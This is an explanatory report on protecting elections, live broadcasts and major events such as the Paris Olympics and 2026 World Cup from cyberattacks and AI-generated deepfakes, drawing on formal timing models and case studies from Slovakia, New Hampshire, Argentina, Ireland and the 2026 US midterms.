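# Protecting elections, broadcasts and major events from AI-enabled attacks and deception

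## What is different about defending an event with a fixed date?

A fixed-date event, such as a vote, a live broadcast or an opening ceremony, is one whose time is public and very hard to change. Such events attract hackers, fraudsters and propagandists. CERT-FR's *Grands évènements sportifs en France* (2024), a threat assessment from the French government's incident-response centre, traces regular computer attacks on major sporting competitions back more than a decade. It attributes the competitions' appeal to attackers to their audiences of hundreds of millions and large flows of money. Attackers can now also use generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video on request.

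Most computer security work has no fixed deadline. A company that finds an intruder in its network can switch off the affected machines and reopen two days later, but a county clerk who finds one on the morning of an election has to keep the polls open. Attackers can strike when a failure would do the most harm. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out that criminals also gain leverage, because an organisation under pressure to keep its services running is more likely to pay a ransom. But the fixed date helps defenders too, because they know well in advance when they will need extra staff and for how long.

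### Elections, live broadcasts and large gatherings

On election day, voters need an open polling place, a correct voter list and a way to cast a ballot, and that evening officials need to count the votes and publish the results. In the United States, state and local officials run all of this, and since 2025 they have had less federal help. Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems, did not open its usual monitoring room that November. An alert service for election offices had also lost its federal funding. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reported that officials in Georgia, Minnesota, Washington and New Mexico said they now pay fees for threat sharing that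 the federal government used to fund.

Officials can fix much of what goes wrong in an election. In November 2024, Milwaukee decided to recount 31,000 absentee ballots, even though this would delay the result, and officials at some polling places extended voting hours (Reinstein and Deliso, 2024, *Milwaukee will rerun 31K absentee ballots, delaying count*). But a recount corrects only counting errors, so it can't help a voter who went home because a false message said the polls had closed, or who chose a candidate because of a faked recording.

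A live broadcast has fewer parts and less room for delay. The pictures have to leave the venue, pass through the broadcaster's systems and reach viewers while the event is still happening. The broadcaster is in charge, but it depends on the venue, satellite and internet carriers, and streaming services. The audience can be very large. On the day of the Paris Olympic opening ceremony, the American network NBC drew 41.5 million viewers across its outlets and France Télévisions more than 24 million, according to *Synthèse de la menace informationnelle ayant visé les Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2024), by VIGINUM, the French state service that watches for foreign interference online. A broadcaster can show an interrupted match again the next day, but by then most viewers will know the score. During the 2024 European football championship, attackers disrupted Polish public television's coverage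 of the national team, including, according to CSIS's *The Cyber Threat to the 2026 World Cup*, the match against Austria.

Large gatherings such as the Olympics or the World Cup involve much more than live broadcasts. The 2026 World Cup had 104 matches in 16 cities across three countries. According to Unit 42, the research arm of a security vendor, each match ran on a temporary network added to the stadium's existing systems and relied on the host city's transit, traffic signals, power, water, airports and emergency services. No single body runs all of these. While preparing for the 2024 Games, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, identified nearly 500 organisations involved in them, in fields from ticketing and accreditation to transport and anti-doping, according to its *Rapport d’activité 2024*. After a disruption, organisers can refund tickets and may be able to move a postponed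 match to another day, but they cannot hold the opening ceremony again.

### Disruption and deception

CERT-FR sorts attackers by motive: profit, destabilisation or espionage. For a defender with a deadline it is more useful to sort attacks by their effect on the event. Disruption stops something from working. Deception makes people believe something false. (A spy who copies a delegation's files and leaves quietly does neither, at least on the day.)

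Attackers commonly cause disruption with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or service with traffic so that real users cannot reach it. They do not need to break in or alter any data. Before the 2024 US election, the FBI and CISA warned that such attacks could block access to voter look-up tools or unofficial results on election night, but could not prevent voting. They said they had no report of a DDoS attack ever stopping an eligible voter from casting a ballot.

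An outage may have a cause other than an attack. Nearly half of the 548 security events that ANSSI logged around the Paris Games were outages, and DDoS attacks caused only a quarter of those. ANSSI notes that a service can also fail because its builders gave it too little capacity. This matters on election day, when legitimate traffic peaks. According to KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026), Washington State officials blocked an attack on an online map of ballot drop boxes in November 2026, on a day when many voters would have been looking for a drop box.

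Phishing uses messages or websites that pose as a trusted party, such as a fake FIFA ticket office, to obtain passwords, money or access. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that it appears to record something that did not happen. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shape opinion by hiding who is speaking. It may use deepfakes, but real footage with a false caption is often enough. Publishers can help people check what they see by attaching provenance data, which is signed metadata or a hidden watermark that records where a piece of media came from. Because deepfakes exist, dishonest people can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and the advantage they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend.

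A fixed date limits the time available to correct a fake. The correction time is the time between the fake's release and the moment a reliable correction reaches the people who saw it. A correction time of two days may be tolerable in an ordinary week, but if the fake appears on the eve of a vote, the correction will arrive after the vote is over.

### How a small failure becomes a large falsehood

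Disruption and deception work well together because a false story is more believable when it explains a real failure. Voters in a queue can see that the scanner is not working, and fact-checkers cannot debunk their photographs of it because they are genuine. The cause of the fault often remains unknown for hours, and in that time anyone can supply a false explanation.

Equipment faults on election day can set off fraud claims without any hacking. In Westchester County, New York, ballot scanners malfunctioned on 3 November 2026 during a close race for the House of Representatives. *Ballot machine glitch hits New York county in tight House race* (Okogba, 2026) reported that local officials insisted they would count every ballot, while right-wing influencers alleged fraud. Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) described baseless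 theories that Democrats or their allies were suppressing Republican votes, and found no sign that anyone had engineered the fault to hurt either party. Equipment trouble in Florida set off similar claims, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Hackers can gain a reputation for attacking an event without touching its systems. On the eve of the opening ceremony of the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy, a group hit more than 120 targets, including hotel portals in Cortina d'Ampezzo and websites of Italian consulates around the world, in what it called retaliation for Italy's support of Ukraine. The attack took down some peripheral websites. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that none of the compromised systems belonged to the Olympic infrastructure, yet the media and the public soon spoke of an attack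 on the Olympics.

Words can also cause a stoppage. DiMolfetta reported that a bomb threat briefly forced voters outdoors at an Ohio polling place on the same day as the Westchester fault.

For this reason officials need a plan for telling people what has happened, possibly while their own website is down, as well as a plan for restoring the service. The FBI and CISA point to news outlets and direct messages to voters as backup channels. The non-profit Center for Internet Security, which supported security operations at the 2026 World Cup, advises organisers to tell the public before the event which channels to trust in an emergency (*3 Lessons for Securing Large-Scale Events*, 2026).

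### A year before to a month after

Published accounts of the Paris Games show how both sides' work was spread over time. VIGINUM published dated examples of what the propagandists did, and ANSSI published an account of the defence.

| Period | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to six months before | Pro-Azerbaijani accounts call for a boycott in July 2023. In November, Russian-linked channels post a threat to Israeli athletes in the style of a Turkish ultranationalist group. | ANSSI takes charge of preventing cyberattacks in July 2022. Awareness work and crisis exercises start in 2023. Audits, about 100 in all, look for weak points before the Games. |
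| The last months | An AI-made video in Mandarin, found on 5 June 2024, likens the Seine to a Ganges full of oil and waste. | ANSSI publishes a threat assessment in April and mobilises on 8 May, when the Olympic flame lands in Marseille. |
| The last two weeks | A man posing as a Hamas member threatens the Games on video. Old clips of violence circulate as evidence that Paris is unsafe. | ANSSI collects all reports of cyber events in one place and keeps a liaison officer with the organisers' security team. |
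| The Games | On the night of the opening, footage of riots in 2023 passes for Paris in flames. | ANSSI and its partners deal with 83 confirmed incidents and 465 minor reports between 8 May and 8 September. |
| The month after | Ticket fraud loses its subject. | VIGINUM publishes its findings, and the Games' suppliers review their logs. |

Attackers started early. According to Free Malaysia Today's *French report flags disinformation campaign targeting 2024 Olympics* (2023), the Azerbaijani campaign ran on 26 and 27 July 2023, starting exactly a year before the opening ceremony. But VIGINUM judged that most of the 43 influence efforts it found were opportunistic reactions to the news, and classed only two as planned and coordinated campaigns.

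Intruders have a more practical reason to begin early. In *Protecting Major Events*, a guide from the security vendor Cisco Talos, Kramarz and Tziakouris (2024) expect them to plant trojans (malicious programs that give hidden access) months ahead, so that they can use or sell the access when the date comes. At earlier Olympic Games, attackers had carried out spying, DDoS attacks and sabotage, notably with the Olympic Destroyer malware at PyeongChang in 2018.

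The guide also schedules the defenders' tasks around the event date. Training staff to recognise phishing should start at least a year before. A few weeks before, security teams should search the networks for intruders and for parts they cannot monitor. Just before and during the event, organisers usually impose a change freeze, a period when nobody may alter working systems except in an emergency. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says critical patches should be installed well in advance, before the freeze begins. A faulty update on the day can cause the disruption an attacker wants. Technicians can try to roll a system back to its last working version, but even a quick rollback may take longer than a ceremony can be delayed. A freeze also makes intruders easier to detect, because any change to a configuration file is worth checking when nobody is supposed to be making changes.

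None of the security events logged around the Paris Games affected a ceremony or a competition, according to ANSSI. Eviden, the company responsible for Olympic IT security, reported 850 incident tickets and "no operational impact", according to InCyber. After the 2026 World Cup, CyberScoop's *What the World Cup can teach us about cybersecurity resilience*, an opinion piece by a former FBI official who now works for a security vendor, also said that no major disruption had come to light, and credited planning. The planning very probably helped, but how much is harder to say, because these are defenders and vendors assessing their own field, and capable attackers may have stayed away.

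According to the CyberScoop piece, a fake ticket site is useless to a criminal a month after the final. In an election, however, a false claim about the ballots can do harm for weeks after the polls close, because officials may still be counting, recounting and certifying the vote.

### What AI changes

AI changes the cost, speed, language quality and scale of an attack. The Paris campaigns offer examples of each, though VIGINUM recorded the attackers' use of AI without measuring how much it saved them.

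Convincing performances have become cheaper to fake. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian disinformation group targets the Paris Olympics* describes how a Russian group used a fake Tom Cruise voice in a bogus documentary attacking the Games. Speed matters most when the subject is the day's news, because propagandists can make new images to match it in minutes. On the day of the opening ceremony, pro-Iranian accounts were already circulating AI-generated images of Israeli athletes attacking Palestinian civilians, with a stolen Amnesty International logo.

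The supposed Hamas member in the July video spoke correct Arabic but made mistakes of intonation, so VIGINUM suspected that it was not his mother tongue. Good synthetic speech can remove that kind of clue. Automation also lets one operator run hundreds of false accounts, with software wording each post a little differently, where operators once pasted the same text everywhere. VIGINUM lists both identical and slightly reworded posts among the signs of an inauthentic account.

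Easier production does not by itself bring an audience, however. Most of the efforts against the Paris Games spread no further than the accounts that launched them and the first accounts to relay them. VIGINUM found that some gained visibility mainly because French public figures with large followings repeated the material. Paid or friendly influencers could also give it visibility. A coordinated set of posts that compared the ceremony unfavourably with Beijing's in 2008 got more than seven million views. Several of the falsehoods needed no AI. A video said to show "thousands of Christians" protesting against the ceremony showed a religious feast in August 2022.

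## When does an attacker gain most by striking?

An attacker who wants to disrupt a vote or a ceremony knows its date and has to decide how long beforehand to act. Striking at the last moment leaves defenders no time to respond, but waiting also has disadvantages. Two formal models, one of political scandals and the other of secret software flaws, help to work out how large these disadvantages are.

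### Credibility against scrutiny

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models a politician's opponent who may at some point obtain damaging material. The opponent knows whether the material is real or fake, but voters do not. The opponent can release it immediately, later or never, and cares only about what voters believe on election day. After a release, journalists and rivals examine the material, and voters gradually learn whether it is real.

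Scrutiny helps an opponent whose material is real but hurts one whose material is fake. If voters ignored when an accusation was made, every opponent with fake material would wait until the end. Voters in the model understand this, so they trust a late accusation less than an early one. A fake released early is therefore more believable at first, but more likely to be exposed before the vote.

Gratton and colleagues describe an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by acting differently. Opponents release real material as soon as they find it and fakes later, so a new accusation is more likely to be fake the closer it comes to the election. Voters' distrust grows just fast enough to cancel out the advantage of escaping scrutiny, so an opponent with a fake does equally well by releasing it on the last day, releasing it a little earlier, or not releasing it at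 all.

A more specific version of the model accounts for the speed of debunking. It assumes that a released fake faces a constant risk of exposure, at a rate λ, and that nobody can prove a real scandal true. Voters then find an accusation more believable the longer it goes without being debunked. If they give it a probability m of being true when it appears, and nobody has debunked it after a time d, they raise that probability to m / (m + (1 − m)e^(−λd)).

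With the values Gratton and colleagues chose for an illustration, the formulas imply that no fakes appear in the first 46% of the campaign and that an opponent whose material would be fake uses it 28% of the time. If the speed of exposure doubles, the first fakes appear 70% of the way through the campaign, and such an opponent uses them 16% of the time. Faster debunking thus leads to fewer fakes, but the remaining ones come closer to the vote.

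To test the model, Gratton and colleagues used a list of scandals about US presidents in their first terms between 1977 and 2008, each dated by its first mention in the *Washington Post*. They counted a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed the wrongdoing, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were spread over the whole term.

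However, the study covered only 15 scandals, and over the full term the difference in timing narrowly missed the usual standards of statistical significance (p = 0.114). The difference was much clearer in the last 60 weeks before the election (p = 0.003), but that result is based on ten cases. Fakes may also appear late because someone made them late. A second test used far more data, from 403 companies that sold shares to the public for the first time. Those that did badly over the next five years had tended to leave investors less time between the announcement and the first day of trading. This supports the general idea, though in a setting far from politics.

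AI lets an opponent produce a fake at any point in a campaign. The model's results still hold if the opponent has a fake ready from the first day, because voters' suspicion, rather than supply, limits the use of fakes in the model. But the model has a single opponent with a single accusation. A real campaign may have hundreds of anonymous accounts, each able to try several fakes and drop those that fail, and real voters may not adjust their trust as carefully as those in the model.

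### Holding a software flaw for an opening ceremony

An intruder who knows a secret flaw in an organiser's software must choose when to use it. Using the flaw may reveal it, and the organiser will then repair it. But if the intruder waits, someone else may find it first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) expresses this choice as a formula.

They describe the choice with three quantities. The stakes are what the attacker would gain by using the flaw in the present situation. Stealth, S, is the probability that the flaw will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work if the attacker leaves it alone. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the flaw only when the stakes reach it. For any threshold, the value of the flaw is

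V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

Here q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts future gains. The attacker picks the threshold that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the rule with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year. They set w at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is 0.1, the attacker should use the flaw on any roll, because the flaw will probably be gone next year. If persistence is 0.8, the attacker should wait for a three or higher, and if it is 1.0, for a four or higher. Greater stealth favours earlier use, because an attacker who can reuse a flaw has little reason to save it. Rare, very large stakes, such as those of an opening ceremony, favour patience. Criminals who sell stolen card details gain about the same on any day, so they should strike at once and continue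 for as long as they can.

In the model, the attacker does not know when high stakes will come. A fixed-date event removes that uncertainty and simplifies the choice. Suppose an attack on the ceremony is worth 100 to the attacker, and using the flaw once leaves it a 30% chance of surviving that month. The attacker can use the flaw today and hope it still works at the ceremony, or save it. The table shows how much the attacker would have to gain from today's attack for it to be worth the risk, ignoring any discount for delay.

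| Time until the ceremony | If an unused flaw has a 90% chance of surviving each month | If it has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 35 | 2 |
| Three months | 49 | 11 |
| One month | 60 | 30 |

An attacker who knows of a long-lasting flaw has good reason to wait for the event, and more so as the date approaches. A lack of attacks in spring is therefore weak evidence that a summer event will be safe. Axelrod and Iliev likewise warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by what they see while the stakes are low. A change freeze may even help the attacker, since an organiser who has stopped installing updates is less likely to fix the flaw by accident.

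The right-hand column shows what happens when flaws do not stay secret for long. Six months before the ceremony, almost any gain is enough to make the attacker use the flaw immediately. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that the growing trade in secret flaws would have this effect, because as more people search, each flaw stays secret for less time and its owner uses it sooner. AI tools that search code should have the same effect, if organisers install the repairs. Older evidence suggested that flaws stay secret for a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for attacks using unknown flaws, and a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws in two popular browsers within three years. Those figures date from well before AI could do much of the searching.

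But AI also helps attackers replace the flaws they lose. An attacker who can quickly find another flaw has no need to save the first, and may strike both in the spring and at the ceremony. Attackers can also study a newly published repair to learn what it fixes. The faster they can do this, the riskier it is to wait until after the event to install the repair.

### How many votes could a late fake change?

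Neither model gives a number of votes. A simple formula can, at least for a fake meant to change how people vote:

Votes affected = N(1 − e) · r · p · (1 − k)

N is the number of voters, and e is the share who have already voted when the fake appears. The fake reaches a share r of the remaining voters, and would persuade a share p of those it reaches to switch sides or stay at home. Finally, k is the share of the people exposed whom a correction reaches in time. The formula assumes that a correction completely undoes the damage for the people it reaches, which is generous to the defenders.

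In this invented example, 40% of an election's 1,000,000 voters have already voted when a fake appears, which leaves 600,000. The fake reaches a tenth of those, or 60,000 people, and would persuade 2% of them, or 1,200, to switch candidates if no correction arrives before they vote. If a correction reaches 60% of the people exposed in time, only 480 switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 1,200 switches change the margin by 2,400 votes, or 0.24 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race.

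The value of k depends on how the correction time compares with the time left before the vote. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours on Twitter (now X) around the 2022 US midterms. Fact-checkers examined only 47% of them. For those, the median time from the first post to the first published check was four days, by which point users had written 79% of the posts. At that pace, the first check of a rumour that began on the Friday before a Tuesday election would appear on election day.

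A published fact-check also has to reach the people who saw the rumour. Posts linking to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the conversation about fact-checked rumours, and right-leaning users, who spread most of the rumours, rarely shared such links. Fact-checkers examined only 19% of rumours about people being prevented from voting, perhaps because a stranger's account of a polling place is hard to verify from a newsroom. Wack and colleagues did not count corrections that carried no link to a fact-check, such as a plain denial from an election office, so the true k was probably higher than these figures suggest. Still, a k of 0.6 looks optimistic for a fake released in the final days. With k at 0.05, the hypothetical fake would affect 1,140 votes.

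**Early voting.** A new fake can't sway people who have already voted. *Democrats leading in ballots as early voting surges to midterms record* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Americans had cast 49.6 million early votes by the evening of 30 October 2026, four days before the midterms. That was more than in the whole early voting period of 2022. Turnout reached 49% of eligible Americans, according to Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). With roughly 245 million people eligible, that is about 120 million ballots, so e, the share of votes already cast, was around 0.4 with a weekend still to go. The protection is uneven, because Alabama, Mississippi and New Hampshire do not offer early voting to everyone.

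Early voting also has a drawback: someone who votes on 20 October after believing a fake cannot take the vote back when the correction comes out on the 23rd. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, describes a study of California's 2008 presidential primary, which found that convenience voting increased the vote shares of candidates who had already withdrawn. Those voters had missed late campaign news, as they would miss a late correction. Because early voting spreads voters' deadlines over many days, it makes a fake on the last weekend less useful to an attacker and one released just before early voting begins more useful. The people who wait until election day may also be less decided than those who vote early, in which case p rises as e does.

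**Cheap AI production.** AI does not change N in a given contest, but it makes small contests worth attacking. Before AI, a fake recording of a candidate for mayor may not have been worth an actor's fee. Attackers can also make versions for different languages and groups, which may raise p, and try many fakes in the hope that one spreads. The effect on r is less certain, since most efforts against the Paris Games never spread beyond the first accounts that relayed them. If people come to expect fakes, p may fall, but they will also be less likely to believe genuine late news.

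**Faster use of software flaws.** An intruder who takes over a newspaper's website or an official's account gains an audience and a trusted name, which raises r and p. Taking an election office's website offline lowers k, because people can no longer check a rumour there.

### Are the last hours always best?

As election day approaches, k falls, which helps the attacker, but the other terms change in ways that hurt. More people have already voted, and fewer of the rest will see the fake before they vote. Suppose the attacker in the same invented election waits until the final afternoon, when 80% have voted and the fake has time to reach only 2% of the others. The fake then affects 80 votes, even with no correction. When it was released earlier, it affected 480, even though a correction reached 60% of the people exposed.

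The mathematician Dorje Brody calculated the best time for an attacker to release a single fake before an election (*Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation*, 2019). In his model, a fake gains strength steadily after its release, while corrections and fading interest weaken it at a rate α. If it is released a time x before the vote, its strength on election day is proportional to x·e^(−αx). This is zero if the fake is released at the time of the vote and greatest when x = 1/α.

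If this wearing-down time, 1/α, is four days, the best moment to release a fake is four days before the vote. A fake released two days before still has 82% of the greatest possible effect, and one released eight days before has 74%. Five hours before the vote, only 13% is left. In this model, a fake released a few days too early keeps much more of its effect than one released a few hours before the vote. In Brody's example of a much slower process, the best date is about ten weeks before the election, and the fake raises a candidate's chance of winning from 47.3% to 52.8%. Brody chose those parameters arbitrarily, so the size of the effect means little.

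Unlike the voters in Brody's model, those in Gratton and colleagues' model suspect that someone is releasing fakes, which gives an attacker another reason to avoid the final hours. But rumours now travel quickly. Wack and colleagues cite an estimate that the median post on X loses its value as information within 80 minutes. If a fake can reach most of its audience in an afternoon, the best time to release it moves closer to the vote, perhaps to the last day or two. The fake audio that appeared two days before Slovakia's 2023 election fits that window.

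Some attacks do work best at the last moment. A false message that the polls have closed is useless a week early, and on election day it needs to fool people for only a few hours. A DDoS attack on a polling-place look-up tool, or an attack that cuts off a broadcast, likewise helps the attacker only on the day of the event.

Attackers who want people to distrust the result can wait until voting is over, when it is too late to change any votes. Of the 135 rumours that Wack and colleagues followed in 2022, 60 began after election day.

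## What have deepfakes released close to a vote done?

A fake that spreads within hours is most dangerous in the last day or two before a vote. Since 2023, people have released deepfakes in the final days of campaigns in Slovakia, the United States, Argentina and Ireland. In the best-known cases, someone denied the fake before the polls closed, and nobody has shown that it changed who won. It is harder to tell whether these fakes reduced any candidate's vote, because the usual methods would miss a small effect.

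### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reported that the recording circulated on social networks and in chain emails, and that tens of thousands of people heard it. IPI, a press freedom organisation, described a still picture of the two speakers with subtitles and poor sound that did not seem authentic.

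Šimečka and Tódová immediately denied that the recording was real, and fact-checkers confirmed that it was fake. But it had appeared during Slovakia's "silence period", when the media may not discuss the election, which restricted the outlets best able to spread the denial. The rule didn't stop people from sharing the fake. On the eve of the vote, Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, posted a link to it for his more than 10,000 followers on Telegram.

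Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won by about five percentage points. Some foreign coverage, including The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), concluded that a deepfake had decided the election. De Nadal and Jančárik dispute this in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024).

One argument that the recording decided the election is that exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. A recording people heard two days before the vote can also hardly explain a gap between the exit polls and the count. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so any votes the recording changed would already be in the polls.

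Fico's victory also had longer-term causes. Websites and social media accounts had pushed pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Voters with these views were likely to believe the recording, but many of them were also likely to vote for Fico without it.

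The vote margin also suggests that the recording did not decide the election. Fico's party finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. Since each voter who switches between the parties changes the gap by two votes, the recording would have needed to switch about 74,000 people. Even if 100,000 people heard it, about three in four would have had to change sides. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, suggests that the recording may instead have brought disenchanted people out to vote, but describes its analysis as speculative. Changing the result this way would have taken even more listeners, since each new voter adds only one vote.

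De Nadal and Jančárik do not conclude that the recording was harmless. Nobody can count how often people forwarded it in private messages, so its real audience may have been much larger. Prominent politicians also shared it, although Fico kept silent. A politician who shares a deepfake gives it an audience and can later claim to have thought it was real.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democrats began receiving automated phone calls in a voice that resembled President Joe Biden's. The voice told them to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general later estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. The caller ID showed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, and some recipients rang it, which helped to expose the fraud quickly. The attorney general's office issued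 a public warning on 22 January, the day before the vote.

A New Orleans street magician made the fake audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*. The federal communications regulator fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired the magician, $6 million. Kramer also faced 13 felony charges, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn the public about AI.

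Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, but his win is weak evidence of how few or how many people the call kept at home. No earlier turnout figure makes a good comparison, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and write-in campaigns for a sitting president are so unusual. Anyone the call did keep at home still lost their vote, even though Biden won.

Tuquero observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Many people had expected it to be the first of a series that year. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who tracks political deepfakes, found no "massive eleventh hour campaign" of false polling-place information before November's presidential election.

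### Fake withdrawals and a fake result in 2025

On the evening of 17 May 2025, a few hours before Buenos Aires voted for its city legislature, a fake video of Mauricio Macri, a former president of Argentina, began to circulate on X. In it, he appeared to say that his party was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and to ask her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri's party complained, and the city's electoral tribunal ordered X to remove the video.

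Adorni won with about 30% of the vote, ahead of the Peronist Leandro Santoro on 27% and Lospennato on 16%. The fake had a better chance than most of changing votes, because Macri's and Milei's parties were competing for many of the same people. But to decide first place, it would have had to move about 3% of all voters from Lospennato to Adorni overnight, or around 15% of the people who would otherwise have chosen her. That seems unlikely, but the election result alone cannot rule it out.

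A similar fake appeared in Ireland a few days before the presidential election on 24 October 2025. It imitated a news bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was leaving the race. The story was more believable because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month. Connolly condemned the video and Meta removed it from Facebook. She won with 63% of the valid votes, a margin so large that the fake could have lost her thousands of votes without changing the outcome.

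Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) described an AI-generated image of Utah election results that appeared that November before the polls had closed. Lieutenant Governor Deirdre Henderson, who oversees the state's elections, warned voters on X not to believe it. A fake early result can persuade people that there is no point in voting, and it can make the real result look suspicious when the numbers differ.

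The three fakes of 2025 were easier to refute than the Slovak recording. A candidate who has supposedly withdrawn can say she is still running, and she is the best authority on that. An election official can point out that no results exist yet. But Šimečka was accused of plotting in private, and he would have denied that even if it were true. Disproving a fake of a secret conversation therefore requires evidence from someone else, which takes time to gather.

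### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The AI-made material that Americans saw before the midterms of November 2026 was mostly advertising, and its sponsors usually published it weeks or months before the vote. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or altered with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By 11 October the totals were 220 ads and more than $137 million, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The group had detected less than $50,000 in spending on such ads for the 2024 campaigns.

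After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a higher total and attributed 90% of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republican Party. If the two totals are comparable, campaigns spent about $50 million on AI-made ads in roughly the last three weeks before the election. Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by the end of October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-made ads accounted for less than 3% of the total.

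The Wesleyan researchers' totals include any ad made partly with AI, whether or not it was deceptive. An AI-generated picture of a handshake, which would once have come from stock footage, counts along with a fake speech by a candidate. The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff look for signs of AI, and they acknowledge that they must have missed some.

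About 69% of the ads in the September count had no AI disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. The true share of unlabelled ads was probably higher, because ads with a disclaimer are easy to find, while an unlabelled ad is counted only if a journalist, a commercial tracker or a member of the research team notices something artificial about it.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent subjects of deepfakes. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published an ad in which a lifelike deepfake of Talarico read out old social media posts that he had written but never read on camera. In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity released six AI-made ads over several days. One showed him in a dress, singing a parody about transgender children based on a song from *The Sound of Music*.

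*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) compared the ads with what Talarico had said. He had called for the southern border to have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". The ad showed him laying out the mat for a group of armed, tattooed men and left out the lock. The song implied that he supported changing children's gender, although he had said in an interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. A deepfake can contain a real quotation and still mislead people about what the speaker meant.

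The six ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Each appearance on a screen counts as one impression, so fewer than 1.4 million people saw the ads, and some of those people lived outside Texas. Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, also ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender.

Sponsors could largely decide for themselves whether to label their ads. No federal rule required labels, and Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, which left the groups free to run their ads in March and June. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* noted that some campaigns did label their AI material voluntarily, though doing so might have backfired. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates* (2024) described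 an experiment with labels modelled on state laws. People who saw Michigan's label, which calls an ad "manipulated", tended to suspect ordinary video editing, and they did not assume that AI was involved unless the label said so.

A label also covers only how an ad was made. Viewers who know that Talarico never sang the song may still conclude that he holds the views in it. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argued that the emotional impact of such an ad can persist even when voters recognise it as synthetic.

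Both parties used the technology. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads during the Texas primaries. In a Republican primary in Kentucky, a deepfake ad showed Representative Thomas Massie having dinner and checking into a hotel with two left-wing Democratic congresswomen. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, found that campaigns were more cautious in 2024, mainly because staff expected voters to punish them for deepfakes. Tim Harper, who worked on that research, told Route Fifty that this expectation was already breaking down in 2025.

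### Foreign influence operations

Foreign governments have also used AI in covert influence operations, though in 2024 they often preferred older methods. One Russian network, which researchers call Storm-1516, hired a woman, rather than generating one with AI, to claim falsely on video that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. The US intelligence centre that tracked such operations concluded in September 2024 that AI had not "revolutionized" them.

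An Iranian operation known as Storm-2035 used ChatGPT to write social media comments and articles for websites posing as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. OpenAI closed a group of the operation's accounts in August 2024. Most of the social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. AI had made it easy to write for two opposed audiences, but the operators still had to find readers. The influence efforts against the Paris Games also had trouble finding an audience.

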